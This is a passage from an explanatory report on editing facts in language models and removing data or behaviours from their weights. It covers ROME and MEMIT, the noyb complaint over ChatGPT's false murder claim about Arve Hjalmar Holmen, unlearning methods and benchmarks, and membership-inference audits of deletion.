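where K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, R holds the gaps between their wanted and current values, and C₀ represents the facts to preserve. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the main difference from ROME. ROME has to reach its one target exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error and may miss each target slightly. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, 96.7% of the new facts came out correctly, and 89.7% did so when the question was reworded. Accuracy on unrelated facts barely moved, from 27.0% to 26.6%.

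Both methods need a subject whose key they can look up, such as "The Space Needle", but the shop's problem is a tendency to give in to customers, which could arise with any product or wording. Even for a plain fact, editing one place may leave intact one of the alternative routes that Hochman and colleagues found.

### What edits do to other answers

Later tests were much less favourable. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct Llama 2 7B's wrong answers. On average, the edited model answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, compared with roughly 96% reported in earlier work. It answered 58.5% correctly when edited with ROME and 55.2% with MEMIT.

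Much of the gap came from how earlier researchers had tested their edits. After each token, they gave the model the correct token to continue from, even if it had just produced a wrong one, and they cut its answer off at the length of the correct answer. If an edit was meant to teach a model that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola, a model that wrote "Horacio Coppola" and then added a second, false husband would have passed.

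An edit should also carry over to facts that depend on it. If a footballer changes clubs, the model should name a new home stadium but the same nationality. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, tested five methods on GPT-J using related facts like these. On average, about 63% of the facts that should have changed did, and about 65% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. Their own method improved both figures by at least 7%, but many errors remained.

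An edit can damage facts with no obvious connection to it. Baser and colleagues give the example of a correction to a political fact that alters an answer about music. They could partly predict such effects from the model's activations before the edit. The more similar two facts' activations were at one middle layer, the more an edit to one tended to disturb the other, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.92 across three models and five editing methods. A vendor could use this similarity to choose which answers to check after an edit.

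Damage from repeated edits accumulates. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that models edited many times with ROME or MEMIT forgot earlier edits and increasingly got other facts wrong. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the average success rate fell to about 10% after 1,000 successive edits. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025), which updated models' knowledge of programming interfaces, models edited with most methods went from solving every test task to solving almost none, and one could only write "defdefdef". The method that held up best there, GRACE, stores corrections in an added module instead of changing the original weights. But GRACE scored 1.2% in Yang and colleagues' test of single edits, the worst of the six methods, so a method's ranking depends heavily on the test.

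Standard checks can miss damage from editing. In three of Anand's five combinations of model and method, 1,000 edits reduced the MMLU score to the level of guessing, while the usual measure of edit success stayed at 100%. With MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU fell only from 62.8% to 60.5%, but accuracy with the conflicting documents fell to 45.4%.

To investigate, Anand took facts that nobody had edited, put a passage with a competing answer in the prompt, and calculated

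ln P(the passage's answer) − ln P(the answer the model gave without the passage)

In the unedited model, these values varied widely, and a large one in either direction was a fairly good sign that the model had sided with the right answer. After the MEMIT edits, the spread shrank by 38% when the passage was false, and large values became a less reliable sign. Random changes of the same size to the same weights had almost no such effect, so the harm came from the specific edits MEMIT made. Undoing those edits in any one of the five altered layers restored only about half of the lost spread, so the harm was not confined to a single layer.

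A vendor that wants to reverse an edit should therefore restore a complete saved copy of the weights. Subtracting an old edit is less reliable if others came after it, because the editing software calculated each later change for weights that already included the old edit. Most of these experiments used downloadable models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and the figures may differ for the larger models that vendors host.

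### When suppression is enough

Suppression can be an adequate remedy when all the harm comes from people reading an output or acting on it. A late refund promise costs the shop money only if it gets past the filter and reaches a customer. The correction has to cover every way of reaching the model, including the app and the developer interface, and someone has to retest it after each update. It gives no protection if the weights can be downloaded, since anyone can then run the model without the filter.

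Suppression does not help the customer who wants her toaster chat erased. It can also block too much, because a filter that stops every answer about a named person stops true answers and answers about other people with the same name.

In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb, a data protection organisation in Vienna, describes an earlier dispute with OpenAI. In April 2024, noyb asked OpenAI to correct or erase a public figure's wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data and could only block it on certain prompts. noyb accepts that blocking may limit the damage, but argues that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to data a company holds internally as much as to data it shares.

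### The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, with three sons and no criminal record. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), he asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" It replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in December 2020, and that he was serving 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder the third. ChatGPT invented the murders, but it gave the correct home town and number of sons, and the age gap between the boys was close to the real one. Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply.

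On 20 March 2025 noyb filed a complaint for him with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. It made three requests:

- that the authority order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and "fine-tune" its model to produce accurate results about Holmen;
- that OpenAI restrict its processing of his data during the investigation; and
- that the authority consider a fine.

By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about a person, and according to noyb it no longer called Holmen a murderer. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that the complaint concerned a version since improved by online search. Web search works like the shop's new index entry, because it gives the model retrieved pages to answer from. But noyb also said in its complaint that OpenAI had released a new model, so outsiders can't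 tell whether the claim disappeared because of the search results, the new weights or both. The original conversation was also still saved.

noyb fears that the false claim remains in the model. It points out that ChatGPT by default uses conversations for training, so the invented story could itself become training data, and that only complete retraining would give Holmen certainty. By that standard, the fine-tuning that noyb asked for might only suppress the claim.

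It is also unclear what could be removed. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that a hallucination is newly generated text, not a copy of wrong training data. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions unresolved*, noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing that linked Holmen's name to a murder. If no such record exists, the story probably came from the model's general tendency to answer questions about unfamiliar names with something plausible, and deleting data about Holmen would not change that tendency.

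OpenAI's response to another complaint has the same limitation. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI told a complainant that its training data is not indexed by person and offered to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs. That would leave the current weights unchanged, and a future model could still generate a false story about a name absent from its training data.

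The Decoder, a German news site about AI, tried and failed to reproduce the murder claim with ChatGPT, Mistral, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude. This is weak evidence against noyb's account, because ChatGPT had changed in the meantime and its answers vary between attempts. Even ten answers without the claim from an unchanged system would be compatible with the claim appearing in up to 26% of answers.

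The missing context is a more serious problem. noyb published only a screenshot of the murder claim, but Holmen had asked about his brother and other things earlier in the same chat. Those messages could have supplied the correct details or otherwise influenced the answer. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory function was off and that the claim also appeared in other users' accounts, but it has not published evidence of this.

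Whether suppressing the claim is enough for Holmen depends on which harm matters most. In Smith (2025), *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*, an American lawyer points out that ChatGPT had not communicated the claim to anyone else, which would make a defamation case difficult. Holmen said he was most afraid that "someone could read this output and believe it is true". A reliable block would address that fear, but not noyb's objection to what OpenAI may still hold.

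No authority has yet ruled on the complaint. noyb directed it at OpenAI's American company and argued that OpenAI's Irish office made no real decisions, but the case went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which now leads it. In late November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb's case page listed the complaint as pending, and the latest entry was an update from the Irish authority dated 30 June 2025.

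## Removing data or a behaviour from model weights

Adding a prompt, a filter or a new index entry does not remove the effect of the 50 bad chats from the shop's tuned weights, and corrective fine-tuning may not remove it either. Removing it requires weights that those chats did not influence. Researchers call this process machine unlearning. The 50 chats to be removed are the forget set, and the other 9,950, whose effect should stay, are the retain set.

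### What counts as removal

Nobody can search weights for a deleted chat, so researchers define removal by comparison with a model that never saw it. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same 9,950 chats produce different models. The comparison is therefore between two distributions, meaning all the models that each procedure might produce and how likely each one is. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require the two to be identical. If A is the training procedure, U the unlearning procedure, D all the data and F the forget set, then

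U(A(D), F) must have the same distribution as A(D without F)

Exact unlearning is a property of the unlearning procedure. Examining a single model cannot prove or disprove it, because models trained on the same data can have different weights, and identical weights can result from different data.

Approximate unlearning allows a gap between the distributions. A strict version borrows two numbers, ε and δ, from differential privacy, a way of limiting how much any one record can affect a result. For every set S of possible models,

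P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Let S be all models that promise late refunds in more than 2% of answers, and suppose that retraining has a 30% chance of producing one. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, unlearning has at most a 33% chance. Setting both numbers to zero gives the exact definition again.

Nearly all methods that come with such proofs were developed for simpler models, such as classifiers, according to Bogen and colleagues. For language models, Ren and colleagues use a looser goal, which is to make the unlearned model's answers as close as possible to the retrained model's:

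choose the p that minimises D(p, p\*)

Here p holds the unlearned model's probabilities for each answer, p\* holds the retrained model's, and D measures the difference. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p × ln(p ÷ p\*) over all answers. Suppose the retrained model answers "Yes" to the kettle question 1% of the time and "No" otherwise:

| Model | "Yes" answers | Divergence from the retrained model |
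|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 8% | 0.099 |
| After one unlearning method | 2% | 0.004 |
| After a harsher method | 0% | 0.010 |

When the goal is to delete data, the target is a model that never saw the 50 chats. That model would still make occasional mistakes, so a model that says "Yes" 2% of the time is closer to the target than one that never says it. But the shop would prefer the harsher method, which produces the model that never says "Yes".

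The retrained model is rarely available for comparison, since unlearning is supposed to avoid the expense of training it. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, therefore give a more practical goal: the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else.

### Retraining, adapters and shards

The simplest exact method is to retrain without the forget set. This is feasible for the shop because the base model never saw its chats, so the vendor can return to the base model and fine-tune it on the other 9,950 chats. If the unwanted text was in the base model's own training data, the vendor would have to repeat all of that training. It could collect many requests and retrain periodically, but Bogen and colleagues say the cost is often prohibitive.

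Deleting an adapter is exact and almost free. In a layer with an adapter, the output for an input x is

W₀x + BAx

where W₀ holds the base model's weights, and A and B are the adapter's two small tables of weights. Without the adapter, the layer computes W₀x, exactly as before. The deletion removes everything the adapter learned, including the 9,950 useful chats, and nothing else. If the customer with the toaster also told her story on a public forum, and the base model trained on that forum, her story remains in W₀.

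Smaller adapters allow narrower deletions. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) proposes giving each user a separate component on top of an unchanged base model and four shared adapters, so that a vendor can delete one user's component without retraining. This fully removes the user's data only if the shared parts never trained on it. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes another method, in which a vendor trains a new adapter on the data to be forgotten (the forget set) and subtracts it from the model. This is only approximate, because the new adapter doesn't learn exactly what the model originally learned from that data.

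Bourtoule and colleagues' own method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), reduces the cost of exact retraining by preparing for it:

1. The developer divides the data into shards, with each example in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
3. Within a shard, it adds the data one slice at a time and saves the weights before each new slice.
4. In use, it combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote.
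5. To delete an example, it retrains only the model for that shard, starting from the last weights saved before the example came in.

Suppose the shop's chats are split into 10 shards of 1,000. One deletion then requires retraining on a tenth of the data. With n random deletions, each shard is unaffected with probability 0.9^n, so the expected number of shards to retrain is 10 × (1 − 0.9^n).

| Deletions handled together | Shards to retrain out of 10 | Shards to retrain out of 100 |
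|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 39 |

Deleting the 50 chats together therefore means retraining nearly everything. Deleting them one at a time would take more work, because retraining a tenth of the system 50 times equals five full retrainings. With 100 shards the saving is larger, but each model learns from only 100 chats and will probably answer less well. Grouping data that is likely to be deleted together also reduces retraining. If the shop had kept each employee's chats in one shard, and three employees had written all 50, it would have to retrain at most three shards. Slices save more time. If a shard has five slices that take equally long to train, deleting a randomly placed chat means repeating three of the five stages on average.

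Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. It was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from a set of house-number photos. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image set, SISA was 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced that loss to about 2 points. Sharding saved time only while there were fewer than three deletions per shard.

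Lizzo and Heck consider SISA rarely practical for large language models, because it needs a special training process and much more storage. A chatbot also can't take a majority vote on whole replies, since ten models would write ten different ones. Qiu and colleagues describe a less demanding variant that leaves the base model unchanged and applies SISA only to small added parts. This would suit the shop, but the vendor would have to set it up before the first fine-tuning run, because it can't divide a finished model into shards.

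### Approximate methods and what they damage

Most research on language models instead starts from the finished model and changes its weights. The oldest approach, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. It makes the recorded replies less probable by minimising

L_forget = average of ln P(reply | question) over the forget set

Gradient ascent is hard to stop in time. In ordinary training, the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the token's probability, so the push fades as P approaches 1. Gradient ascent has the same factor but drives P towards zero, so it keeps pushing at nearly full strength even after the reply has become very improbable. The weights that produce "you will get your money back" also help to produce other polite English sentences, so these deteriorate too. Ren and colleagues describe the method as highly sensitive to its settings and liable to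 cause significant losses of general ability.

A retain term counteracts some of this damage:

L = L_forget + λ × L_retain

The number λ sets the strength of the retain term, L_retain, which can be the ordinary training error on the retain set or the KL divergence between the new and the original model's predictions for it. The forgetting and retain terms can push the same weights in opposite directions, and abilities that the retain set does not exercise get little protection. If the shop's retain set contained only English chats, its assistant might get worse at French without L_retain changing much.

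Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a forgotten reply, divided by the probability it gave originally. NPO minimises

−(2 ÷ β) × average of ln σ(−β × ln r), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

The gradient of this formula is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β). With β = 1, the multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the reply is a tenth as probable as before, and 0.02 once it is a hundredth as probable. The updates therefore shrink as the reply becomes less probable, which delays the collapse. With β close to zero, the multiplier stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

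The brake does not help NPO tell apart what the model learned from the forget set and what it learned elsewhere. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used both methods to make a model forget single Wikipedia articles. Facts that also appeared in other articles faded about as fast as facts found only in the target article. The shop's assistant could similarly forget the 30-day limit along with the exceptions to it.

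Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of replies. It trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, text from the forget set produces activations close to a random list of numbers, while other text produces the same activations as before:

L = average of ‖h(forget text) − c × u‖² + α × average of ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h and h₀ are the activations of the new and the original model, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push along u, and α is the weight of the retain term. Later layers then receive noise when the subject comes up, and the answers become useless or incoherent. Similar text may trigger the same effect, so a customer with a valid claim for a faulty kettle might receive nonsense. Ren and colleagues classify this method as suppression because it redirects the model's knowledge and does not try to erase it. They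 also classify training a model to reply "I don't know" as suppression.

### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU and MUSE are two benchmarks for comparing these methods. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains questions and answers on 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget some. The model can't have read about these authors anywhere else, so researchers can fine-tune a second model on only the remaining authors and use it as a clean comparison. MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses real text from the Harry Potter books and news articles. It checks whether the model still reproduces passages, answers questions about them, or shows signs of having trained on them. It also checks whether the model keeps its other abilities and whether the method works with large forget sets and repeated requests.

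Results are often hard to compare. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which combines several benchmarks in one software package, notes that researchers had not tested new methods on every benchmark, and that TOFU lacked MUSE's membership inference test, which looks for signs that the model trained on a given text. Lizzo and Heck report that one group of methods retained abilities well on both TOFU and MUSE. These methods train a second model to remember the forget set, then subtract its token scores from the main model's during generation. They leave the main model's weights unchanged, so they are also a form of suppression.

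A vendor with many customers would receive deletion requests continually. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues tested repeated deletion in October 2026 on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, using five successive requests, each to forget two TOFU authors. "Overlap" in the table below measures how much of the wording of the forgotten answers the model still produces. "Ability" is the harmonic mean of scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts, so a single bad score lowers it sharply. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.25, while their ordinary average is 0.63.

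| Method | Ability after request 1 | Ability after request 5 | Overlap after request 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.93 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.641 | 0.224 | 0.07 |
| Gradient ascent with COP | 0.641 | 0.566 | 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.658 | 0.456 | 0.21 |
| NPO with COP | 0.614 | 0.571 | 0.33 |
| SimNPO | 0.613 | 0.554 | 0.36 |
| SimNPO with COP | 0.614 | 0.600 | 0.38 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.634 | 0.056 | 0.03 |

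Low overlap with the forgotten answers does not by itself show successful unlearning, because the lowest overlaps come from models so badly damaged that they can barely answer anything. SimNPO, a version of NPO that does not need the original model for comparison, kept 90% of the original ability when combined with COP, with an overlap of 0.38. Even a model never trained on the authors would score above zero, because a plausible guess shares some words with the right answer. The table has no retrained model, so it is unclear how much of the 0.38 comes from memory.

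Belieni and colleagues' own addition, COP (Continual Orthogonal Projection), prevents each new request from disturbing earlier ones. When an update changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the layer's output for an input x changes by ΔW × x. COP stores the main directions of the inputs that earlier forget sets produced and removes those directions from every later update. Suppose an earlier request produced the input (1, 0), and a new update would add (3, 4) to a row of weights. The output for the old input would change by 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. COP reduces the update to (0, 4), which makes the change zero. Each request adds to the stored directions, leaving fewer available for later updates.

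COP also helped remove information about real people that the model had learned in its original training. The researchers tried to remove 20 of these people in five groups. SimNPO with COP reduced the overlap from 0.72 to 0.15, while the ability score stayed at about 0.72. That is higher than the untouched model's 0.497 because the method trained on the same retained people who appeared in the ability test. Belieni and colleagues ran each test once, on models with at most 3 billion weights. They warn against treating COP as certified deletion or as sufficient for legal compliance.

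Five requests are few for a commercial service. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) made models that handle images and text forget private documents over up to 100 successive requests. With the best method that repeatedly alters the current model, accuracy on general questions about images fell from 76.7% after 20 requests to 48.0% after 100. With the paper's own method, which merges models, it was still 76.8% after 100. These figures measure retained ability, not whether the documents stayed forgotten. *ICU-Bench* (2026), the test that supplied the documents, found that existing methods had only limited success at keeping earlier documents forgotten over long sequences of requests.

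### When the data is gone but the behaviour stays

Even a perfect method might not give the shop the result it wants, because a model's outputs also depend on patterns learned across many pieces of data, as Bogen and colleagues' telephone-number example showed. Another of their examples is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The only training pictures showing Mickey Mouse were personal photographs, yet the generator can produce recognisable pictures of him.

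It is hard to decide how much data to remove. To keep a model from drawing Spiderman, a developer could remove every official picture and still miss pictures of people dressed as him for Halloween. If the developer also removed everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, the model would lose much that nobody objected to.

The shop has the same problem. In its earlier tests with retrieval switched off, the tuned model promised late refunds in 3% of answers and the base model in 0.3%. Suppose the vendor retrains without the 50 chats and the rate falls to 1%. The deletion is exact, and it removes most of the increase that fine-tuning caused. The rest may come from other chats in which staff offered compensation, such as a voucher. If the shop removes those chats too, its assistant may become less helpful to customers who deserve a voucher.

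A customer can also reintroduce information that the shop has removed. If he writes, "Your colleague refunded my neighbour's toaster on day 75", the precedent is back in the model's prompt. Shumailov and colleagues, cited by Bogen and colleagues, call this "ununlearning", where information in the prompt lets a model behave as if that information had never been removed.

One reply is that removal was meant to erase a record's contribution to the model, not to control outputs. Bourtoule and colleagues set that goal, and exact retraining achieves it whatever the model outputs afterwards. Bogen and colleagues accept this for some purposes. For example, someone who objects that a company used her data without consent may not mind that the model can infer similar things from other people's data. Choquette-Choo and Papernot, who co-wrote the critique, helped to develop the field as two of SISA's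 inventors.

Experiments also show that removing data often changes a model's outputs, provided the removal is broad enough. When Liu and colleagues deleted partial matches as well and retrained, the new model could complete almost none of the deleted passages. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, tried to extract 10,000 mathematical documents from several models. They recovered 1.6% from a model trained on the documents and 0.1% from one trained on none of the mathematical data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of up to 5 billion weights without data on certain specialist subjects. These models fell further behind ordinary ones on those subjects as size increased, so better generalisation did not make up for the missing data.

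Ghosal and colleagues help explain when Bogen and colleagues' argument applies. They retrained a model without certain Wikipedia articles and tested it on facts that appeared only in those articles. The model could no longer predict some facts, but it still got others right because it could infer them from what it had learned elsewhere. Removing data therefore works well for information that cannot be inferred, such as the date of one customer's refund, but much less well for a tendency that a model can pick up from many other texts, such as generosity towards people who complain.

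The shop could retrain the model to remove the chats' effect, and use a prompt or filter to block the promises it still makes. Bogen and colleagues point out that removing data and blocking outputs sometimes conflict. For example, a filter that blocks the toaster customer's details may need to keep a copy of them to recognise them.

### Training models for later removal

Developers can also plan for deletion by confining what a model learns from certain data to known parts of its weights. In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains a separate module, called an expert, alongside a public model whose weights stay fixed. A router decides which experts process each token. The largest version has 37 billion weights and combines the public model with experts for seven collections, including news, code and Reddit posts. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect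 on other tasks. Since the owner's data affects only its own expert and that expert's entry in the router, deleting both removes the data's influence exactly, as with an adapter. But to withdraw a single article, the owner has to retrain the expert.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve some weights in every layer for one subject. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and treated the articles in three ways:

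- articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights;
- articles labelled as other subjects passed through the model with the reserved weights set to zero; and
- articles with uncertain labels changed all the weights.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The resulting model was worse at biology than a model that was trained without the biology articles and performed equally well on other subjects. Learning general knowledge took about 6% more computation. Knowledge removed this way was harder to restore by further training than knowledge suppressed with RMU.

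The method's main advantage is that it tolerates mislabelled data. Labelling is difficult at this scale. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter that catches 98% of hazardous biology texts, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. Once the reserved weights specialise in biology, unlabelled biology articles mostly change those weights too. Roland and colleagues found the same effect with GRAM, a method that trains a removable module for each of several subjects. They measured how much the model still knew about a removed subject, expressed as the share of full ordinary training needed to reach the same level. With only half of the data labelled, the figure was 60% for GRAM and 85% for filtering. A single GRAM run also replaced the five runs that filtering would have needed for five different combinations of subjects. Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM on the largest models or established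 whether later training as a chatbot would mix the subjects again.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reported less encouraging results from an earlier attempt to use a similar technique to confine repeated passages to certain neurons, the small units that make up a layer. The model performed worse than a standard one even before those neurons were removed, and removing them made it worse still. Shilov and colleagues also found that an older version of the technique damaged general performance more than their own version did.

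Ghosal and colleagues' method, called NULLs, makes much smaller deletions possible. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a separate source. In every layer, all articles share a backbone of 500 neurons. Each article also uses its own 100 neurons, selected at random from a pool of 8,000 and fixed by its title. Facts that appear in only one article tend to be stored in that article's 100 neurons, where few other articles disturb them. Facts that many articles repeat are stored in the backbone. When the researchers switched off an article's 100 neurons and used those of the most similar article instead, the model lost the facts unique to the first article and kept the shared ones, much like a model retrained without it.

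Switching off an article's selection of neurons leaves their weights in place, however, so it is closer to suppression than to deletion. Developers can make it permanent by setting those weights to zero, but each neuron also belongs to the selections of about 75,000 other articles (6 million × 100 ÷ 8,000). One deletion would remove an average of only 1.25 neurons from each other article's selection. After 100 deletions, about 72% of the pool would be gone (1 − 0.9875^100), so developers would still need to retrain the model occasionally.

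If a vendor offered such a model for fine-tuning, the shop could treat each chat as a separate source and delete the toaster customer's chat within seconds. The refund promises would be harder to remove, because NULLs separates what is unique to one source from what many sources share. A behaviour common to 50 chats would probably be stored at least partly in the backbone, and deleting the chats would not remove it from there.

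## Checking that a removal from weights took place

Suppose the shop asks the vendor to remove the 50 bad chats from the tuned model, and the vendor says it has. The assistant now promises late refunds less often, but a filter or a new system prompt could have had the same effect. To find out whether the chats still influence the weights, the shop needs a test aimed at the chats themselves.

### Membership inference

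Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a model trained on a given example. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text from its training data than to other text of the same kind. Researchers express this as the loss, the average of −ln P over the text's tokens, which is lower for more probable text. Some texts are easy for any model, so a tester can divide the tuned model's loss by the base model's:

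score = loss under the tuned model ÷ loss under the base model

If the toaster chat has a loss of 3.0 under the base model and 2.1 under the tuned one, its score is 0.70. A chat that was in neither model's training data might score 0.90, with its loss falling from 3.0 to 2.7 only because the tuned model has learned how the shop's staff write.

The tester then pairs each forgotten text with each text in a comparison group that the model never trained on. The AUC (area under the curve) is the share of pairs in which the forgotten text has the higher score. For example, if three forgotten chats score 0.70, 0.75 and 0.92, and three comparison chats score 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the forgotten chat has the higher score in two of the nine pairs. The AUC is therefore 0.22, which suggests that the forgotten chats still influence the model. If the two groups were indistinguishable, the AUC would be about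 0.5, so many evaluations treat a value near 0.5 as a sign of forgetting.

However, a weak membership inference test also gives 0.5. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, cite evidence that these tests often do little better than guessing on large language models. The tester should therefore run the test before unlearning too, because a score of 0.5 afterwards isn't evidence of deletion if the score was already 0.5. A badly damaged model can also score 0.5, since it may assign every text an equally low probability. If the comparison group differs from the forget set in more than whether the model was trained on it, the score can be far from 0.5 even after a perfect deletion.

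### What exact retraining scores

In November 2026, Gulati and Wunder (*Deletion You Can Check*, 2026) evaluated the test by applying it to models that had certainly never trained on the forget set. They paired each of two text collections, ArxivMIA (research paper abstracts) and BookMIA (book excerpts), with each of two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. In each of three runs per pairing, they drew 200 records to forget and 800 to retain, fine-tuned an adapter on all 1,000, then trained another from the same base model on only the 800. The comparison group was 300 records labelled in the collections as probably absent from the base models' original training data.

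A valid test should give the retrained models an AUC of about 0.5. Gulati and Wunder set the acceptable range at 0.45 to 0.55 before their main runs.

| AUC after exact retraining | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

On BookMIA, the test would have rejected a deletion that was exact by construction. The labels indicate which text was probably in the base model's original training data, but the deletion concerned the later fine-tuning. The forgotten and retained excerpts came from one pool of books and the comparison excerpts from another, so fine-tuning on the retained excerpts probably made the forgotten ones easier to predict too. The AUC on BookMIA was about 0.46 before fine-tuning, so checking the base model alone would not have revealed the problem.

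For Qwen on BookMIA, Gulati and Wunder then replaced the comparison group with 300 unused excerpts from the same pool as the forget set, and the AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the first result. They did not repeat it with Llama, so it supports their explanation for only one of the two failures.

The shop could easily make the same mistake. If it compared its 50 chats with another shop's, even a perfectly retrained model would predict the style of the shop's own staff more accurately. A better comparison group would be recent chats from the same shop that were never used in training, including some in which staff granted forbidden refunds.

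### Why every approximate method failed

With a valid test, Gulati and Wunder could judge approximate methods. They required each unlearned model to meet three main conditions at once:

- its AUC lies between 0.45 and 0.55;
- its loss on the forget set moves at least half as far as retraining would move it, while its loss on the retain set moves by no more than a fifth of that distance; and
- its perplexity rises by no more than 10% on retained and on unrelated text.

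Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. As an example of the second condition, suppose retraining raises the loss on the 50 chats from 2.1 to 2.6. An unlearned model with a loss of 2.4 has achieved 60% of that increase, which is enough. Its loss on the other 9,950 chats must also change by no more than 0.1.

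On ArxivMIA with Llama, exact retraining met all the conditions in all three runs, but no tested setting of three approximate methods did. The first method alternated gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The second combined negative preference optimisation (NPO) with ordinary training on the retain set. The third, SCRUB, trained a copy of the original model to imitate it on retained records and diverge from it on forgotten ones.

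Some badly broken models would have passed if membership inference had been the only test. Four of the seven gradient ascent settings had an average AUC within the acceptable range but multiplied perplexity on retained text by between 13 and 49 million. Averaging across runs can also hide failures in individual models. One setting met the second and third conditions on average, but only one of its three models met both, and none passed the membership test.

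Ordinary maintenance also affects these measurements. Training the ArxivMIA model on 200 new records, without deleting anything, moved its loss on the forget set 13% of the distance that retraining would have moved it. A vendor that updates a model and deletes data in the same week therefore needs to separate the two effects.

The experiments show that a vendor should first validate its test on at least one retrained model. They used models with at most 1.5 billion weights, small adapters and only three runs per combination, so they don't establish that these methods fail everywhere. The shop's vendor can afford to retrain a model, but it could then simply deploy that model. If the data was part of the base model's original training, the vendor usually can't afford to retrain even once.

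### Identifying the deleted records

An auditor with copies of the model from before and after unlearning can try to identify which records the vendor removed and compare them with the list of deletion requests. The simplest method ranks records by how much their loss rose between the two versions. In Gulati and Wunder's experiments with exact retraining, this took 0.067 seconds per record on one graphics card. At that speed, checking 10,000 chats would take about 11 minutes, though a larger model would take longer.

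The ranking was almost perfect, but deleted records are rare, so many of the records it flags may still be false alarms. If a share π of records was deleted, and the auditor flags a share t of those and a share f of the others, then

precision = πt ÷ (πt + (1 − π)f)

Precision is the share of flagged records that the vendor deleted. If there is one deleted record for every 100 others, the proportion of deleted records, π, is 1/101. If the auditor catches 90% of deleted records and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the precision is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 5), or about 15%. To reach 50%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9%. In the shop's case, with 50 deletions among 10,000 chats, the same detector would flag 45 deleted chats and about 500 others.

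Gulati and Wunder's two best detectors had AUCs above 0.99, but their projected precision ranged from 37% to 79% with one deletion per 100 other records. That may be enough to notice that a vendor ignored most deletion requests, but it is weak evidence of whether one customer's chat was removed.

This kind of audit creates a privacy risk. An insider with both versions of the model and a list of candidates could learn who had asked for deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, by Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, shows that even deletion that perfectly imitates retraining can expose the records that remain, so the remaining customers may be affected too.

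### Evidence supplied by the vendor

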